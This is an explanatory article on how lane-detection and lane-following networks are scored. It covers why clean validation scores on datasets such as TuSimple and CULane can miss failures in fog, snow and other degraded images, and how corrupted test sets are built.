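# Testing lane detection and lane-following networks in bad weather and degraded images

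## Lane detectors, lane-following networks and their usual scores

A lane detector is a neural network that finds the lane lines in a camera image. A detector that does well on ordinary images can do worse on snowy ones. In *HG-Lane*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called CLRNet only on ordinary images. It scored 83.0 out of 100 on ordinary test images and 46.1 on images with computer-generated snow.

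Lane detectors serve driver-assistance functions such as lane keeping and lane departure warning. A lane-following network turns the camera image directly into steering, without first detecting lane lines. Engineers train both kinds on recorded driving and usually test them on more driving from the same ordinary conditions. The result is called the clean score. How useful this score is depends on what the network outputs, what it measures, and which roads and weather the test images show.

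### Five designs for a lane detector

A lane detector outputs a short list of lines, each a series of points in the image. The detector in *GFSR* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) represents a line as 72 points at fixed heights, so the network mainly has to predict the horizontal position at each height, plus a confidence that the line exists. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts current detectors into five designs. For testing, the important difference is how much each design assumes about the shape of a lane line.

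A segmentation network labels every pixel as lane line or background. It assumes almost nothing about shape, so a later step has to turn a mask that may be patchy into lines. The detector introduced in *Spatial As Deep* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2017) does this by taking the strongest pixel in every twentieth row and joining these pixels with a smooth curve.

A keypoint network finds points on the lane lines and then groups those that belong to the same line. The only assumption is that a line is a sequence of such points. If a few points are missing because a truck hides them or the paint is worn, the network can split one line into pieces or merge two neighbouring lines.

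Anchor networks such as CLRNet start from a set of straight candidate lines. For each candidate, the network predicts whether a lane line lies near it and how far the line is to the left or right of it at each height in the image. This works well as long as lane lines are roughly straight.

Row-wise classification picks one position in each image row for each lane line. This relies on the line running away from the car and crossing every row once, which isn't true on sharp bends or for lines that are nearly horizontal in the image.

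A curve-fitting network outputs the coefficients of a formula, often a polynomial, so every line it produces is a smooth curve. A small error in one coefficient can cause a position error that grows along the line. Sato and Chen (2022) point out in *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* that these networks also tend to predict straight lines, because most lines in the training data are straight.

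Speed is part of the reason for the stronger assumptions. Sato and Chen cite a row-wise detector that processes more than 300 images a second with 95.87% accuracy on TuSimple, a standard test set, and a segmentation detector that processes 75 a second with 96.64% accuracy. Curve fitting needs so little computation that OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, can run it on a device much like a smartphone. The assumptions probably matter most when the image is poor, because snow or glare leaves few pixels of paint visible and the detector has to fill the gaps using the assumed shape. A detector that uses straight anchors may then extend a line correctly across a bright patch, or wrongly continue it straight where the road bends.

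### DAVE-2, a network that steers

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2, NVIDIA's lane-following network. It takes one image from a camera behind the windshield and outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius in metres. A right turn with a radius of 500 metres corresponds to 0.002, a straight road to 0, and left turns have negative values. The inverse is convenient because the radius becomes infinite when the car drives straight.

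The network has nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable parameters. A fixed layer first normalizes the image. Five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the image, then extract visual features, and three fully connected layers turn those features into a steering value. The team had recorded about 72 hours of human driving by March 2016, storing each image with the driver's steering command at that moment, and did not label lane lines. Training adjusted the parameters to reduce the mean squared difference between the network's command and the driver's. For lane following, the team kept only footage in which the driver stayed in a lane, sampled it at ten images a second, and included extra curves so that the network would not favour driving straight.

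Recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of returning to the middle of the lane, because such drivers rarely stray from it. A network trained only to imitate these recordings slowly drifts off the road. To prevent this, Bojarski and colleagues added views from two side cameras, along with images that they had artificially shifted and rotated. They paired each image with a steering command that would return the car to its proper position and direction within two seconds.

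NVIDIA continued the work under the name PilotNet. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), one of the team's initial questions was whether video paired with human steering commands contains enough information to learn to drive. More recent research systems give camera images and text to a vision-language model, a network that processes both. LMDrive, one of the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, drives a simulated car this way.

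### Their place in a lane-centering system

Automated lane centering is the driver-assistance function that steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. A typical system has three modules. The perception module is the lane detector, which finds the lane lines in the camera image. The lateral control module uses a standard control method to calculate the steering angle that will follow the path midway between the lines on either side of the car. The actuation module turns the steering wheel. The camera then takes its next image from the car's new position, and the cycle repeats.

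DAVE-2 replaces both perception and lateral control, leaving only actuation. Bojarski and colleagues add that nobody can say exactly which of its layers extract features and which steer. So it has no intermediate lane lines to check against a label, and a tester has to judge the steering itself. A lane detector's lines can be checked, which is one reason most published scores are for lane detectors. In 2022, Sato and Chen described the three-module arrangement as the industry standard and gave accountability and safety as the reasons.

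### What accuracy and F1 count

The older of the two usual scores comes from a 2017 competition run by the company TuSimple. Human annotators mark each lane line as a series of points at set heights in the image. A predicted point is correct if it lies within 20 pixels horizontally of the labelled point at the same height. Accuracy is the number of correct points divided by the number of labelled points.

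TuSimple also scores whole lines. A predicted line is a true positive if more than 85% of its points are correct, so a line with 40 labelled points needs at least 35 correct. A predicted line that falls short is a false positive, and a labelled line without a successful match is a false negative. Precision is the share of predicted lines that are true positives, and recall is the share of labelled lines that the detector found. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

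CULane, the larger dataset Pan and colleagues published, keeps F1 but changes the test for a match. The scoring program draws the predicted and labelled lines as strips 30 pixels wide, then divides the area the strips share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called intersection over union, or IoU. The original paper counted a line as found if its IoU exceeded a loose threshold of 0.3 or a strict one of 0.5. Papers now report F1 at the 0.5 threshold as the main result and often add F1 at 0.75. *SAMIRO* (2025) still used the 0.5 threshold for CULane and point accuracy for TuSimple, so the definitions have hardly changed in eight years.

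A sideways error of a few pixels can decide whether a line counts as found under this rule. If a prediction has exactly the right shape but lies d pixels to the left of a vertical lane line, the two 30-pixel-wide strips share a width of 30 − d and together cover a width of 30 + d, so the overlap is (30 − d)/(30 + d). At 8 pixels the overlap is 22/38, or 0.58, and the line counts as found. At 10 pixels it is exactly 0.5. At 12 pixels it is 18/42, or 0.43, and the line counts as missed. The 4-pixel difference between these found and missed lines is about 0.25% of the width of a CULane image, which is 1,640 pixels. At the 0.75 threshold, the limit is a little over 4 pixels. Lines that lean, as most do in a road image, tolerate a somewhat larger horizontal shift.

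Suppose the image has four labelled lines, and the detector places three perfectly and the fourth 12 pixels off. Under CULane's rule, the misplaced line is a false positive and the label it fails to match is a false negative. Precision and recall are both 3/4, and F1 is 0.75. Had the detector left out the fourth line, precision would have been 1, recall 3/4 and F1 0.86, so a slightly misplaced line lowers F1 more than a missing one. TuSimple's accuracy would have counted the misplaced line as fully correct. Sato and Chen find no justification for the 20-pixel and 85% limits. Whether such scores predict driving performance is a separate question.

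F1 also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. The network produces many candidate lines, each with a confidence value, and discards those below the threshold. A lower threshold keeps more correct lines but also more false ones. Confidence is only a rough guide to how accurately a line is positioned. Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.40 between a candidate's confidence and its overlap with the labelled line, and raised it to 0.69 by also training the network to estimate the overlap.

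### TuSimple, CULane and the meaning of "clean"

TuSimple consists of 6,408 labelled images of US highways with two to four lanes, recorded in good weather at different times of day. Traffic is light, the lane markings are clear, and the annotators did not label lines that were hidden or worn away.

CULane is harder and about twenty times as large. Pan and colleagues collected more than 55 hours of video from six vehicles in and around Beijing and extracted 133,235 frames of city streets, country roads and highways. They used 88,880 frames for training, 9,675 for validation and 34,680 for testing. Annotators marked up to four lines per image. They also drew in lines that were worn away or hidden by vehicles, because a useful detector should infer these from the rest of the scene.

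Neither TuSimple nor CULane tests bad weather. *Datasets for Lane Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and Bringmann, 2025), a review of 20 lane datasets, lists both as clear weather, with TuSimple recorded by day and CULane by day and night. However, *Lane detection in complex scenes based on end-to-end neural network* (2020), which compares detectors on CULane, shows a rainy night among its example images. CULane has no category for rain, fog or snow, so any wet frames count toward the scores for other categories. Gamerdinger and colleagues consider the conditions in both datasets too limited for them to remain suitable, though both are still widely used.

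CULane's test set has one normal category and eight difficult ones: crowded roads, night, missing paint, shadow, arrows on the road, dazzling light, curves and crossroads. Pan and colleagues report that the difficult categories make up 72.3% of the images. A "clean" score on CULane means only that the test images come from the same collection as the training images. The score already averages over many images with darkness or glare.

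The table compares the detector released with the CULane dataset to the best result published on it by mid-2026. The figures are F1 at the 0.5 threshold, except for crossroads, where false detections are conventionally counted instead.

| CULane category | Pan and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.6 | 94.3 |
| Arrow | 84.1 | 90.5 |
| Shadow | 66.9 | 83.5 |
| Crowded | 69.7 | 80.2 |
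| Curve | 64.4 | 77.7 |
| Night | 66.1 | 76.6 |
| Dazzling light | 58.5 | 76.0 |
| No line | 43.4 | 55.4 |
| Crossroads (false detections) | 1,990 | 880 |
| All categories | 71.6 | 81.5 |

Most of the progress came in the difficult categories, above all glare and shadow. Scores on normal images had little room left to improve. At the stricter 0.75 threshold the 2026 detector scores 65.0, so a fair number of the lines it finds are only approximately placed. Progress on the overall score has become very slow. *DiffusionLane* (2025) had claimed the record with 81.32, and the 2026 result of 81.46 is 0.14 points higher.

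Scores on TuSimple have little room left to improve. The 2017 competition winner, by Pan and colleagues, already had an accuracy of 96.53%. *Structure-Enhanced Features and Quality-Aware Dynamic Anchor Scoring for Robust Lane Detection* (2026) reports one of the latest results, an F1 of 97.49, up from 97.31 for the detector it modifies, but differences this small are almost no use to someone buying driver assistance.

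OpenLane, a dataset of 197,788 frames from Phoenix and San Francisco, leaves more room for improvement. It includes rain and fog, and up to 24 lines in a frame. *PoseDriver* (2026) reports the best F1 on it, 63.6, with 61.0 at night and 58.3 in extreme weather. These figures are not directly comparable with CULane's because OpenLane labels every line in view. F1 falls by about five points in extreme weather, far less than CLRNet's falls in snow. One likely reason is that OpenLane's training images also include rain and fog.

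### Distribution shift, open loop and closed loop

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and validated a network and those in which it is used. It can come from a corruption, which is a change to the image, such as fog, snow, blur or noise, that nobody designed to fool the network. It can also come from a new camera or another country's road paint. Whether a condition counts as a shift depends on the network. Snow is a shift for a detector trained only on TuSimple, but not for DAVE-2, whose original training data included snow, fog and rain.

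All the scores above come from open-loop tests, in which the network processes recorded images and its output has no influence on the next image. One can also test a lane-following network this way, by comparing its steering with the driver's on recorded frames, but the comparison doesn't show how small errors add up in a moving car. Suppose the network's value for 1/r is wrong by a constant 0.001 on a straight road, which amounts to a very gentle curve. The error on each recorded frame is tiny, but if nothing corrects it, a moving car will be about 0.001 × s²/2 metres off its line after s metres, or one metre off after about 45 metres.

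In a closed-loop test the network drives the car, so each output changes the next input. The car's lateral deviation, its distance from the centre of the lane, can then grow from frame to frame, or the network can fail to correct an error in one frame and correct it in the next. Bojarski and colleagues built a closed-loop simulator from recorded video. It computes where DAVE-2's steering would have taken the car, shifts the next recorded frame to match that position, and feeds the shifted frame to the network. If the car gets more than one metre from the lane centre, the simulator counts an intervention and resets the car's position.

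The score is the percentage of time the network drives without human help, assuming each intervention takes six seconds. Ten interventions in 600 seconds therefore give 90%. The team then measured the same percentage on real roads, excluding lane changes and turns, and found about 98% for a typical drive in Monmouth County, New Jersey. They gave no separate figure for rain, fog or snow.

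## Why validation on normal images can miss failures

The 98% that NVIDIA measured for DAVE-2 in New Jersey is an average over the roads, light and weather on that drive. A clean score is likewise an average over the conditions in the test images. It is close to performance in use if the driving has the same mix of conditions, but can be far off otherwise.

### Two averages with different weights

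Suppose engineers sort all driving into conditions such as dry daylight, rain and snow. Let p_c be the share of driving that takes place in condition c, and q_c the share of validation images that show it. Let s_c be the detector's success rate in that condition, meaning the share of frames in which it finds every lane line. Then:

Performance in use = Σ p_c × s_c

Validation score = Σ q_c × s_c

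Difference = Σ (q_c − p_c) × s_c

Suppose a lane detector succeeds on 95% of dry frames, 85% of rainy frames and 40% of snowy frames, and that driving is 85% dry, 10% rainy and 5% snowy. Its overall success rate in use is 0.85 × 95% + 0.10 × 85% + 0.05 × 40%, or 91.25%. A validation set of only dry images would give 95%, and that score would be the same whether the detector succeeded on every snowy frame or on none.

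The overall F1 is also an average of the F1 in each condition, but with slightly different weights, since each condition is weighted by its number of labelled plus predicted lines. If a detector stops predicting lines in fog, the foggy images contribute fewer lines to the count, so its F1 of zero there gets only about half the weight it would have had if the detector had predicted the usual number of lines and got them all wrong.

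Collecting more dry-road images only makes the estimate of the dry-road success rate more precise. If that rate is 95%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of the estimate with 1,000 independent frames, and about 0.14 points with 100,000. The success rate in use is still 91.25%, however many dry frames are tested.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact formula for this kind of error. A sample's average differs from the population's by ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ, where f is the fraction of the population sampled, σ is the standard deviation of the measured quantity, and ρ is the correlation between an individual's value and whether that individual was sampled. Random sampling keeps ρ very close to zero. Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for people reporting a vote for Donald Trump in a large survey on the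 2016 US election. Even with a ρ that small, answers from 2.3 million people, 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. For a lane detector, the population is every frame that cars' cameras will ever record. The sample is a tiny fraction of it, and ρ is positive if recording teams prefer clear days, when detectors do well.

Adding more normal training images also has a limited effect on overall performance. When Zhao and colleagues trained CLRNet on six times as many normal images, its F1 on normal test images rose from 83.0 to 87.3. Its F1 across all six test categories, five of which contain computer-generated weather or darkness, rose only from 68.7 to 68.9. F1 rose by almost six points on snow images and fell by more than seven on night images.

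To correct the weights, a tester needs to know p_c, which published figures give only indirectly. According to the US Federal Highway Administration's page *Road Weather Management Program*, about 12% of US crashes between 2019 and 2023, or some 745,000 a year, were weather-related. Rain or mist accounts for 77% of these, snow and other freezing precipitation for 18%, and fog, smoke and other low-visibility conditions for 4%. Low visibility therefore plays a part in roughly 0.5% of all crashes, or about 30,000 a year. But these are shares of crashes, which depend on how dangerous a condition is as well as how often people drive in it. The right weights also vary from place to place, since cars in Phoenix are almost never driven in snow.

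### Rare conditions and long runs of errors

Even a correctly weighted average can hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, and a detector succeeds on 98% of ordinary frames and 40% of foggy ones. Its correctly weighted average is 97.4%, the same as that of a detector that succeeds on 97.4% of frames in every condition. But the first detector fails on 60% of foggy frames, and 23% of all its failures occur in fog. Testers need a separate success rate for fog to see this difference.

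The average also doesn't show whether errors are scattered or consecutive. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of the frames in 100 half-hour drives, recorded at ten frames a second. If the failures are scattered at random, each drive has about 180 among its 18,000 frames, and nearly all of them last a tenth of a second. The chance that any given five frames in a row all fail is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. At 30 metres a second, the car covers three metres during a single failed frame, and a controller can use the lines from the previous frame. If instead the detector makes no errors on 99 clear drives and fails throughout a foggy one, the average is still 99%, but the car in the fog has no lane lines for half an hour.

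Real failures tend to cluster, as in the foggy case, rather than occur at random, because neighbouring frames share the same weather, road and camera. The usual confidence interval assumes independent frames, so it is too narrow for video. CULane's test frames come from only six vehicles, so they provide far fewer independent trials than there are frames.

### Different networks with the same clean score

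Engineers also use validation scores to choose between networks, and a clean score can be a poor guide to that choice even if the average is accurate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training conditions. Suppose one lane detector relies mainly on the painted line and another mainly on the kerb and guardrail. On clear roads the two cues agree, and both detectors may reach the same F1. But only the guardrail is useful when snow covers the paint, and only the paint is useful when roadworks move the lane away from the guardrail. Training that rewards only the clean score does not favour either detector.

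This differs from the more familiar explanation, in which every well-trained network learns a misleading cue because it raises the score on clean images. If that were the only cause, two networks trained in the same way should fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. They trained it 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and other random parts of training. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images, 30 times. They tested all 80 networks on corrupted images at the highest of five severity levels. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

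| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The accuracy of the 50 ResNet-50 runs varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on clean ones. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst runs on pixelated images were about 11 points apart. A network's accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones, since the confidence interval for every correlation between the two included zero. The researchers also found that the results of ten networks that detect eye disease in retinal photographs varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

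Even so, the drop shared by all 50 runs, from 76% to about 20%, is much larger than the spread between them, so choosing the best seed would not have prevented a large drop. The experiment included no lane detectors. If they behave similarly, a published drop in snow for one trained network is one value from a range, and a tester would need to train the same design several times to measure that range.

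A single training run also produces many candidate networks. Engineers save copies of the network at intervals, called checkpoints, and keep the one that scores best in validation. Klingner, Müller and colleagues studied this choice in *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, using the open-source driving simulator CARLA. They used TransFuser, a network that plans a path through city streets from camera images and lidar (laser distance measurements). They trained it four times, saved a checkpoint after every five passes through the training data, and tested the checkpoints on ten long routes in a town absent from that data. The driving score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of each route completed with penalties for collisions and for running red lights or stop signs. Within one training run, the score fluctuated between about 5 and 35 without settling.

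Validation loss, the error on recorded driving, correlated poorly with driving scores. Averaged over the four runs, the checkpoint with the lowest loss scored 17.5 on the test routes, barely above the 17.1 for the last checkpoint. Choosing the checkpoint that drove best on 12 other long routes gave 27.1, and choosing by 22 short routes gave 23.0. The expert program that TransFuser had learned to imitate scored 46.8. Closed-loop validation needs enough routes, because a single blocked car can change the result for a whole route. Checkpoints chosen using only six long routes averaged 15.6.

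TransFuser has to handle junctions and traffic lights, so these numbers do not apply to a lane-following network. But engineers train and validate lane-following networks in much the same way, by measuring their error against recorded steering. Klingner and colleagues kept the weather at clear noon, and choosing networks by their loss still selected ones that drove poorly. Their better selection rule uses no information about fog or snow.

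*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports cases in which, across random seeds and lengths of training, networks with higher clean scores did worse under distribution shift. In such cases, selecting the checkpoint with the best clean score would tend to give worse performance under shift than picking one at random.

A validation set with only a few foggy images can still miss failures in fog. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for stopping networks from relying on misleading cues, and most of its datasets had only two validation images for each rare group. Validation scores clearly overestimated test performance, and on the harder datasets they sometimes led to the wrong choice of training settings. A detector that succeeds on half of all foggy frames has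 a 25% chance of succeeding on two independently chosen ones, so about five of 20 such detectors would get both right by chance.

### When clean accuracy predicts the ranking

There is also a good deal of evidence that clean scores are informative. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical classifiers to large neural networks, and measured their accuracy on ordinary and shifted test images. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, the points usually fell close to a straight line, so models with higher clean accuracy also had higher accuracy under shift. For 790 models tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with synthetic fog added, the line explained 99% of the variation. Changing the size of the network, the length of training or the number of training images changed both accuracies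 but left the models close to the same line.

The line is straight only after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.7% becomes 2. Miller and colleagues show how such a line can arise in a simple case. Take two classes of points, each forming a bell-shaped cloud around its own centre. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width of the clouds by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. A linear classifier with clean accuracy a then has a shifted accuracy a′ given approximately by

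Φ⁻¹(a′) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(a)

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transformation. The random movement almost drops out because, in a space with very many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the one the classifier uses. With α/γ = 0.7, a clean accuracy of 95% becomes 87.5%, and 98% becomes 92.5%. The better classifier is still better, but its error rate has gone from 2% to 7.5%. A clean score can thus give the right ranking and still be badly wrong about the level, and the level is what matters for deciding whether a car should steer itself in fog.

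The argument requires that the shift be unrelated to what the classifier learned and that the noise keep its pattern. Plain random noise breaks the second condition because, unlike photographs, it varies independently from pixel to pixel. On CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation with this noise, but 93% with noise that had the same statistical pattern as the images. The worst case was a set of tissue slides, where models with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at a new one. Miller and colleagues suspect that the similarity of images from the same slide contributed. When they replaced a varied test set with altered copies of a few images in a simulation, the models' accuracies under shift spread further apart. Lane video also contains many similar images, since thousands of frames may come from one road on one afternoon.

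These results are consistent with those of D'Amour and colleagues. Miller and colleagues compared models across a wide range of clean accuracy, whereas the 50 ResNets differed by about a tenth of a point, so the scatter around the line hides any trend. Both situations occur among lane detectors. The best CULane detector of 2026 scores about ten points higher than the original one, and it is very likely also better in most bad weather. The two most recent record holders have almost the same score, so we can't tell from their scores which performs better in fog.

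### Subsets in which the trend reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the straight-line relationship between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on shifted ones can result from averaging over a mixed set of shifted images. Their method, OODSelect, searches such a set for images on which the trend breaks down. It found coherent groups, in some cases more than half of the shifted test set, in which models with higher clean accuracy had lower accuracy on those images. MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* gives an example from chest X-rays, where models that were better at diagnosis overall were worse for patients with an enlarged heart or central chest cavity. Because OODSelect looks for reversals, the size of these groups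 doesn't estimate how often a condition picked in advance, such as fog, would show one. The results do show that an overall "bad weather" score can rise while the score for one kind of bad weather falls.

The same problem can affect whole test sets. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) works out when a shifted test set can reveal that a model relies on a spurious correlation, a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but not everywhere. The cue has to change in a way that hurts models relying on it. Clean and shifted accuracy should then not be strongly positively correlated across models, but in most popular test sets they are. On this view, the straight-line relationship between the two accuracies is partly a product of the shifts researchers chose to test.

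In CULane, vehicle positions are a plausible cue of this kind. The dataset's labels include lines hidden by traffic, so a detector can raise its score on clean images by inferring lane positions from the vehicles. On a snowy road, drivers often follow the cleared tracks instead of the painted lanes, and a detector that relies on vehicles could then be wrong more often than one with a lower clean score. Adding synthetic snow to images of ordinary traffic would not reveal this problem, because the vehicles stay where they were.

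Labelling errors can also reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), networks were trained on satellite images until they reproduced even the wrong labels. Their accuracy under shift then fell as their clean accuracy rose. Stopping training early preserved the normal trend. Lane detectors may have the same problem because labels for worn or hidden lane lines are partly guesses, although the experiments did not include any lane detectors.

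*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods that estimate a network's accuracy from its outputs on unlabelled images, which could remove the need to label foggy ones. The methods ranked networks fairly well on groups of images without strong spurious correlations, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. They failed where such correlations were strong, which is also where a network's score on normal images is most likely to mislead.

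### Synthetic corruptions and real conditions

The easiest addition to a set of clean validation images is a set of artificially corrupted ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked whether success on corrupted images carries over to unmodified photographs from new sources. They evaluated 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 test conditions. Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on new photographs very well, as it did in the later work by Miller and colleagues, so the researchers needed a measure of robustness that did not simply reward better classifiers. Their measure, effective robustness, is a model's accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy predicted from its clean score by the trend across models. For example, if the trend predicts 70% for a model and it reaches 73%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage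 points.

Many models with special training had high effective robustness to synthetic noise, blur and weather. This robustness hardly carried over to ImageNetV2, a test set of new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure; the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was 0.24. Training on much larger and more varied data helped most, but even then the best model reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points.

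For lane networks, this result is a reason not to treat a better score on corrupted images as proof of general robustness. It is weaker evidence about weather, because ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtle ways that have little to do with fog or snow, so there was no strong reason to expect training on synthetic fog to help. Taori and colleagues also averaged over many corruptions, and they note that some, such as brightness and blur, were better predictors than others.

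Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, made a comparison much closer to lane detection. They took networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of ordinary city driving. They tested them on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at severity level 3 of 5, and on ACDC, a collection of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average result over all the corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the result on ACDC. Individual conditions differed widely:

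| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Results on synthetic snow predicted well which networks cope with real snow, even though the two kinds of image look different to a person. Results on synthetic fog were poor predictors of results on real fog, and results with a frost overlay predicted them better. The low figure for night is less surprising, because the brightness corruption makes images lighter.

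Agnihotri and colleagues are more optimistic than Taori and colleagues and conclude that synthetic corruptions are generally a reliable proxy for real ones. The two groups disagree partly because Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores. A network that is better overall tends to do better on both synthetic and real images, which raises the correlation, and Taori and colleagues had removed that effect. A high correlation also reflects only how similarly the networks rank on the two kinds of images, not how much performance any of them loses in real snow. For a lane detector that labels pixels, synthetic snow therefore looks like a reasonable way to compare candidates before winter, but a ranking in synthetic fog needs checking against real foggy images.

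## Building a corrupted test set and scoring the loss

Scoring a network separately on fog or snow requires labelled images of those conditions, and the usual lane datasets have almost none. Testers can apply filters to photographs that already have labels, render scenes in a simulator, have a generative model repaint photographs, or film real bad weather. They must then choose which corruptions to include, how strong to make them, and how to combine the results into a score.

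### Where the images come from

A filter is a short program that calculates a new image from an existing one. It takes very little computing, and because most filters change only the brightness or colour of pixels, the lane labels stay valid. Each corrupted image can be compared with the clean original, so any difference in score is due to the corruption. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied 15 filters at five strengths to three labelled collections, including Cityscapes. Doing the same to CULane's 34,680 test images would produce 2.6 million images. One of the 15 filters, elastic transformation, stretches and squeezes small regions of the image, so it can move a lane line away from its label. Under CULane's scoring rule, a vertical line that is just over 10 pixels off counts as a miss, so a tester who uses this filter should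 warp the labels too.

Filters can also run while a network is driving in a simulator. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) timed the filters in their software library, PerturbationDrive, on small images. Most took less than 10 milliseconds, within the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames a second. A simulator test needs no lane labels, because the tester only has to check whether the car stays on the road.

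For *DRIVE-C*, Aher (2026) filmed ten clips of about four seconds each on two April days in Michigan and made 600 corrupted versions of them. The clips lack detailed labels, and corrupting them doesn't add any. A tester can still measure how much a detector's lines move when fog is added, but would have to mark the true lines before calculating F1.

A simulator provides exact labels because it stores the position of every line. For *SnowyLane*, Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues (2025) built a map of German rural roads in CARLA, the simulator that Klingner and colleagues used, and added a layer of snow to the road surface. Most of the work is in building the map and the snow model. The images are less realistic than photographs, so a detector trained on photographs has to handle computer graphics and snow at the same time. SnowyLane therefore includes 20,000 summer frames, and a tester can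 use the score on these to separate the effect of the graphics from that of the snow.

Generative models can repaint a photograph as a snowy scene, adding the reflections and grey sky that a simple filter leaves out. Zhao and colleagues made the HG-Lane images this way and asked 20 people to rate their realism from 1 to 5. They reported an average of 4.15, compared with 3.75 for an older method called CycleGAN, but no rating for real photographs. The danger is that the model may also shift the lane lines slightly.

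Filming in real weather gives the most realistic test images but takes the longest. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Real-Time Lane Detection Method with Fog-Enhanced Feature Fusion*, built their FoggyLane dataset by filming in the Chinese cities of Suzhou and Urumqi between October 2023 and January 2024. They collected 1,086 images this way, added 337 from two YouTube videos, and labelled them all by hand. Real foggy images have no matching clear images of the same scenes, so a low score may partly reflect harder roads. The team balanced the types of road between training and test images, but if frames from one drive ended up in both, the test score would be too high.

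The table compares the sizes of four sets. In *Foggy Lane Dataset Synthesized from Monocular Images for Lane Detection Algorithms*, Nie, Xu and colleagues (2022) used a fog filter to make the largest.

| Set | Source | Corrupted or bad-weather images | Lane labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FoggyCULane (Nie and colleagues) | Filter on CULane photographs | 107,451 | Reused from CULane |
| SnowyLane | Simulator | 60,000 | Computed from the map |
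| HG-Lane | Generative model | 25,000, including 10,000 of night and dusk | Reused from CULane |
| FoggyLane | Filmed fog | 1,423 | Drawn by hand |

### Fog and the distance to the marking

Fog affects an image in two ways. Droplets scatter away part of the light coming from the road, and they scatter daylight into the camera, which adds a grey veil. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard formula for this to add fog to Cityscapes photographs:

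I = R × t + L × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

R is the brightness of a pixel in the clear image, I is its brightness in fog, and L is the brightness of the fog itself. The transmission t is the share of the road's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d, in metres, or the thickness of the fog, β, increases. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 0.05, which is 2.996/β metres.

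At a visibility of 50 metres, β is 2.996/50, or about 0.06. For a marking 30 metres away, t is e^(−1.8), or about 0.17. Suppose the paint has a brightness of 200 on a scale of 0 to 255, the asphalt 80 and the fog 220. In the foggy image, the paint becomes 217 and the asphalt 197. The difference between them falls from 120 to 20, which is 17% of the original contrast. The fog adds the same brightness to both, so the share of contrast that remains is t.

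| Visibility | Contrast left at 10 m | At 30 m | At 60 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 300 m | 90% | 74% | 55% |
| 150 m | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 50 m | 55% | 17% | 3% |

The first three rows are the fog levels in *SynFog* (2024), a dataset of simulated fog. Even at the densest of these levels, a marking 30 metres ahead keeps more than half its contrast. A good result on these images is therefore little evidence that a network will work in the 50-metre fog in the last row.

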